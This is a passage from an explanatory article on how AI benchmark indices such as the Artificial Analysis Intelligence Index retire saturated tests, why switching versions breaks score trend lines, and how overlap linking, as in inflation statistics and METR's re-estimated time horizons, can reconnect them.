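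#### Retiring tests from an index

An index can also stay informative by replacing its saturated tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, does this regularly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page describes version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The page lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and the full Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" tests. The index now uses the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond instead of the full Humanity's Last Exam, and only the hardest 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

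AA-Briefcase, the largest single component of the knowledge-work category, rates models partly by comparing their work in pairs. As with chess ratings, a model's rating rises when it beats strong opponents, so there is no maximum score. But if two models' reports are both better than the judge can assess, the result of the comparison becomes random and the ratings stop diverging.

Replacing tests keeps models' scores distinguishable but breaks the trend line, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. According to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, both scored 53 when Artificial Analysis changed versions on 7 September 2026. Neither model had become worse, but Astra's score fell by about 8 points and Fable 5.1's by about 13, which turned a clear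 lead for Fable 5.1 into a tie. A chart that joined the two versions would show a false decline in AI performance in September 2026.

Statistics offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because products disappear from shops. They price the old and new products in the same month and use the overlap to connect the two series. An index of AI models can do the same by running older models on the new tests, and the ECI includes such overlaps in its calculation. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, which makes its index easier to explain, but the score depends more directly on which tests the company chooses.

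The overlap is possible only while the old models are still available. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the testing software. The trend since 2019 therefore still begins with three models that METR has never tested on the new tasks.
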